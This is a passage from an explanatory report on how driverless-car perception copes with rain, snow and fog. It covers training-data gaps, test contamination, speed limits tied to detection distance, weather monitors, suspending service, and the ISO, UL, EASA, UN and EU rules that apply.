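*WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha, 2026) tested lidar detectors on real rain and snow. It started with detectors trained on about 3,000 summer scans from Michigan State University's Four Seasons dataset, then added two kinds of bad-weather data. For the first kind, software placed simulated raindrops or snowflakes at random in the summer scans and removed a laser point whenever the reflection from a drop or flake would have been stronger than the object's.

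The second kind was real scans from rain or snow that no person had labelled. The summer detector labelled them, making many mistakes. Where one of its boxes contained very few laser points, the researchers rearranged those points into the shape of a typical car, pedestrian or bike, so that training on a wrong label would do less harm.

| Added to the summer scans | Real rain (PV-RCNN++) | Real snow (Voxel R-CNN) |
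|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4 | 24.3 |
| Simulated weather | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Real scans without human labels | 25.4 | 30.3 |
| Both | 25.6 | 31.3 |

The scores are averages for cars, pedestrians and bikes, out of 100. Simulated snow raised the score by almost 8 points, while simulated rain lowered it slightly. The two columns come from different detectors, so the difference may not be entirely due to the weather. In rain, nearly all of the improvement came from the real scans.

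Most of the loss remained in both cases. The two detectors averaged 55.9 and 57.2 in summer, so the best versions recovered only about 12% of the loss in rain and 23% in snow. These versions also produced more false detections, which could cause needless braking.

Detectors trained with simulated and real snow were better at finding cars in rain than detectors trained with simulated and real rain. As with ACDC, a developer who lacks examples of one kind of bad weather may therefore benefit from examples of another.

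### Training on the test

Passing a test scenario is much weaker evidence that a system works once developers have used that scenario for training. Suppose a search finds 100 scenarios in fog, spread over ten streets, that the system fails. The developer retrains the system on all 100 and runs them again, and it now passes 98. The system may have learned to handle fog in general or only on those ten streets.

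Holding some scenarios back helps to distinguish the two. The developer could train on the failures from seven streets and keep the other three for testing. If the system then passes 98% of the scenarios on the first seven streets but 60% on the other three, the 60% is the better guide to how it will perform on a new street. Splitting the scenarios at random wouldn't work as well, because one frame could end up in training and an almost identical one, taken a second later, in the test. Clear2Fog avoided this by keeping all the real foggy images from any one scene together.

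Developers can also contaminate a test by using its results to choose between versions of a model, even if they never train on it. *A-BDD* (2024) describes a set of BDD100K images with artificial rain, fog and glare. The study took a segmentation network that scored 50.7% on real rain images from ACDC and retrained it separately on each of 35 synthetic sets. The best version scored 52.1%. But the study saved each version at the point in training where it did best on the ACDC images, then reported its score on the same images.

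Choosing the best of many versions makes any improvement look larger. If retraining had no real effect and the scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best of 35 versions would still beat the original network by about 1.3 points on average, close to the 1.4 points reported. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since most of the synthetic sets raised the score, but testing on new rain images would give a fairer estimate. The result for the higher learning rate in the Clear2Fog experiment has the same weakness, because the researchers compared learning rates on the test images.

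As a safeguard, teams usually keep separate scenarios for training, for choosing between versions and for a final check. If a team changes the system after each failed final check and then reruns the same scenarios, the system gradually adapts to them, so the team needs new ones from time to time.

Testing on held-out scenarios from the same simulator can't show whether a system has learned the simulator's version of fog rather than real fog. The detectors trained on Clear2Fog's images did better than the clear-weather detector on held-out synthetic streets but slightly worse on real fog.

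A second simulator offers some protection if it produces fog in a different way. But Clear2Fog, *FogDrive* and Chaar and Weidl's software all build on the same basic formula for camera images, so a detector could learn the formula's errors from one and pass a test in another. A set of real foggy images that the team never uses for training or selection is a better final check, even if it is too small to estimate a failure rate precisely.

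### Slowing down and changing sensors

If fog shortens the distance at which a car can detect a pedestrian, changing a decision rule may be quicker than improving the detector. A car that always drives slowly enough to stop within its detection distance doesn't need to see farther. If d is that distance, a the braking rate and t the delay before braking, the highest safe speed is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

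With the earlier values of 6 metres per second squared for braking and half a second for reaction time, a car that detects pedestrians at 60 metres can drive at up to 86 km/h and still stop in time. If fog reduces the detection distance to 25 metres, the limit drops to 52 km/h. If the road is also wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 44 km/h.

This rule works only if the car has an estimate of its current detection distance, which it can't measure directly from the pedestrians it misses. It could estimate visibility from how quickly contrast fades along the road, or from the distance at which it stops detecting lane markings and parked cars. Driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic also raises the risk of being hit from behind, especially in fog.

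A different sensor can extend the detection distance. Fog barely affects radar, but Chaar and Weidl note that radar has limited spatial resolution and can struggle with small or distant objects. So it may detect a stationary truck through fog but not reliably detect a child. The software also has to learn how much weight to give each sensor, which requires examples in which fog has degraded one but not the other.

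### Recognising the condition

Handing over or stopping requires software that recognises when conditions have become too difficult. Tesla's degradation detection failed to do this in several crashes. Recognising bad conditions should be easier than finding every pedestrian, and it needs less detailed training data because someone only has to label an image as foggy, not mark everything in it.

Recognising bad weather in images automatically is still difficult. *A-BDD* trained a weather classifier on photographs from the internet and tested it on real images from ACDC. The classifier recognised 68% of the foggy images, and when it reported fog, it was right 94% of the time. The second figure would probably be lower on the road, where fog is much rarer than it was in the test.

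If the test contained four conditions in equal numbers, the classifier mistook about 1.4% of the other images for fog. If only 1 in 1,000 images on the road were foggy, the same classifier would raise about 21 false alarms for every foggy image it recognised. It wasn't designed as a safety monitor, and a real monitor could combine many images with data from other sensors. But collecting more images takes time. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in two seconds, so it could be well inside a fog bank before the monitor had enough images to act on.

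What happens next depends on whether anyone is there to take over. A supervising driver needs a few seconds of warning. A robotaxi has to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping in a reasonably safe place. In dense fog on a fast road, that place may be some distance away, and the car must reach it in conditions it can't handle. Developers therefore need to test the drive to a safe stop as well as the warning.

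### The cost of excluding a condition

Excluding a condition from the ODD is often the fastest response, because an operator can suspend its service without changing the software. The operator loses trips as a direct result, and how many depends on how well it can forecast the condition. Suppose a city's streets flood on five days a year, and a cautious forecast predicts four of them but also gives 16 false alarms. The operator would suspend service on 20 days, or 5.5% of the year, and its cars would still meet floods on the day the forecast missed.

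Suspending a robotaxi service in a storm also moves some of the risk elsewhere, because some passengers will drive themselves and others will walk or wait in the rain. If they would have been safer in the robotaxi, despite its weaknesses, the suspension makes the city slightly more dangerous, but it makes the city safer if people stay at home instead. A company that reports only its own crashes would look safer in either case.

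An operator that excludes certain weather from its service can still send out a few cars in that weather, with trained safety drivers and no passengers, so that the coverage gap doesn't become permanent.

Changes during a trip are harder to exclude. Take the earlier robotaxi that fails on 1 drive in 10 million in clear weather and 1 in 1,000 in dense fog, where dense fog affects 1 drive in 1,000. If the operator cancels every trip that would start in fog, but fog forms after departure on a tenth of the affected drives, the remaining fog failures are

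0.001 × 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million.

Cancelling trips would remove 90% of the fog failures, but the rest would still equal all the failures in clear-weather driving, doubling the overall failure rate. To reduce it further, the car would have to recognise fog as it formed and get off the road.

Sudden fog could also affect a whole fleet at once, as the San Francisco power cut did, and hundreds of cars might then need a safe place to stop.

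### What the standards ask for

Several standards call for developers to show that they have looked for gaps in training data and dealt with them, but no standard specifies how much fog or flooding a system must have trained on.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It addresses hazards that can exist even when nothing is broken, such as when a camera and detector both work as designed but miss a pedestrian. Li and colleagues searched for this kind of hazard in fog. The standard sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Finding a coverage gap moves a situation from the unknown hazards to the known ones, and the four responses are ways to make it acceptably safe. Koopman worries about the unknown hazards that remain.

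UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient, rather than meet a set pass mark for driving in fog. An assessor can object that the tests covered only light fog or that the training data included the test scenarios. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but the result depends on how well the assessor finds flaws in the argument.

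In its machine learning guidance, updated in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to show that their data are both complete and representative for the conditions of intended use. The two can conflict when a condition is rare. BDD100K, in which 0.19% of images are foggy, may be fairly representative of the weather American drivers meet, but it isn't complete enough to test a detector in fog. A developer may therefore need to add examples of rare conditions, then weight the examples to restore the true proportions when estimating an overall failure rate.

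### The UN and EU rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, but they are not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries party to the underlying treaty six months to object to one of the two texts, draft UN Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

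The two texts resemble UL 4600 more than a conventional crash test. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-fail tests.

Manufacturers will also have to show that their tests meet strict credibility criteria, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a June proposal that would require them to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. Under such a rule, a company that used CARLA's built-in fog would have to disclose that the fog doesn't affect lidar. An assessor would then know not to accept the results as evidence about a car that relies on lidar.

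Another proposal during the negotiations would give assessors a form of held-out test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an approval authority could identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. It could also vary the scenarios the manufacturer had already tested, including at the edge of the ODD and as the car leaves it. A car that had learned to pass a fixed list would be more likely to fail these variations. The test works only if the assessor chooses some variations after the software is final, because otherwise the manufacturer could train on them too.

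A UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These determine, for instance, how far from a pedestrian a simulated car must stop for an assessor to trust that the real car would stop in time.

Since 2022, European Union rules have allowed the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, with a limit of 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. The text of the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes criteria for judging a manufacturer's results from virtual toolchains. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit, but only for cars that park themselves. These cars drive at no more than 30 km/h within a defined parking area, where conditions vary far less than on a public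 road.

The parking rules also cover a car that only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief error in its estimated position. To avoid a needless stop, the car may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside. A similar rule for weather would be riskier, because a car that briefly lost and regained sight of the road might be in the first patch of a fog bank.

None of this yet binds robotaxis in the United States, where the floods and school-bus incidents happened. NHTSA (2026) has asked for public comments on the second UN text, a Global Technical Regulation, to help form the US position on it and on possible domestic rules.
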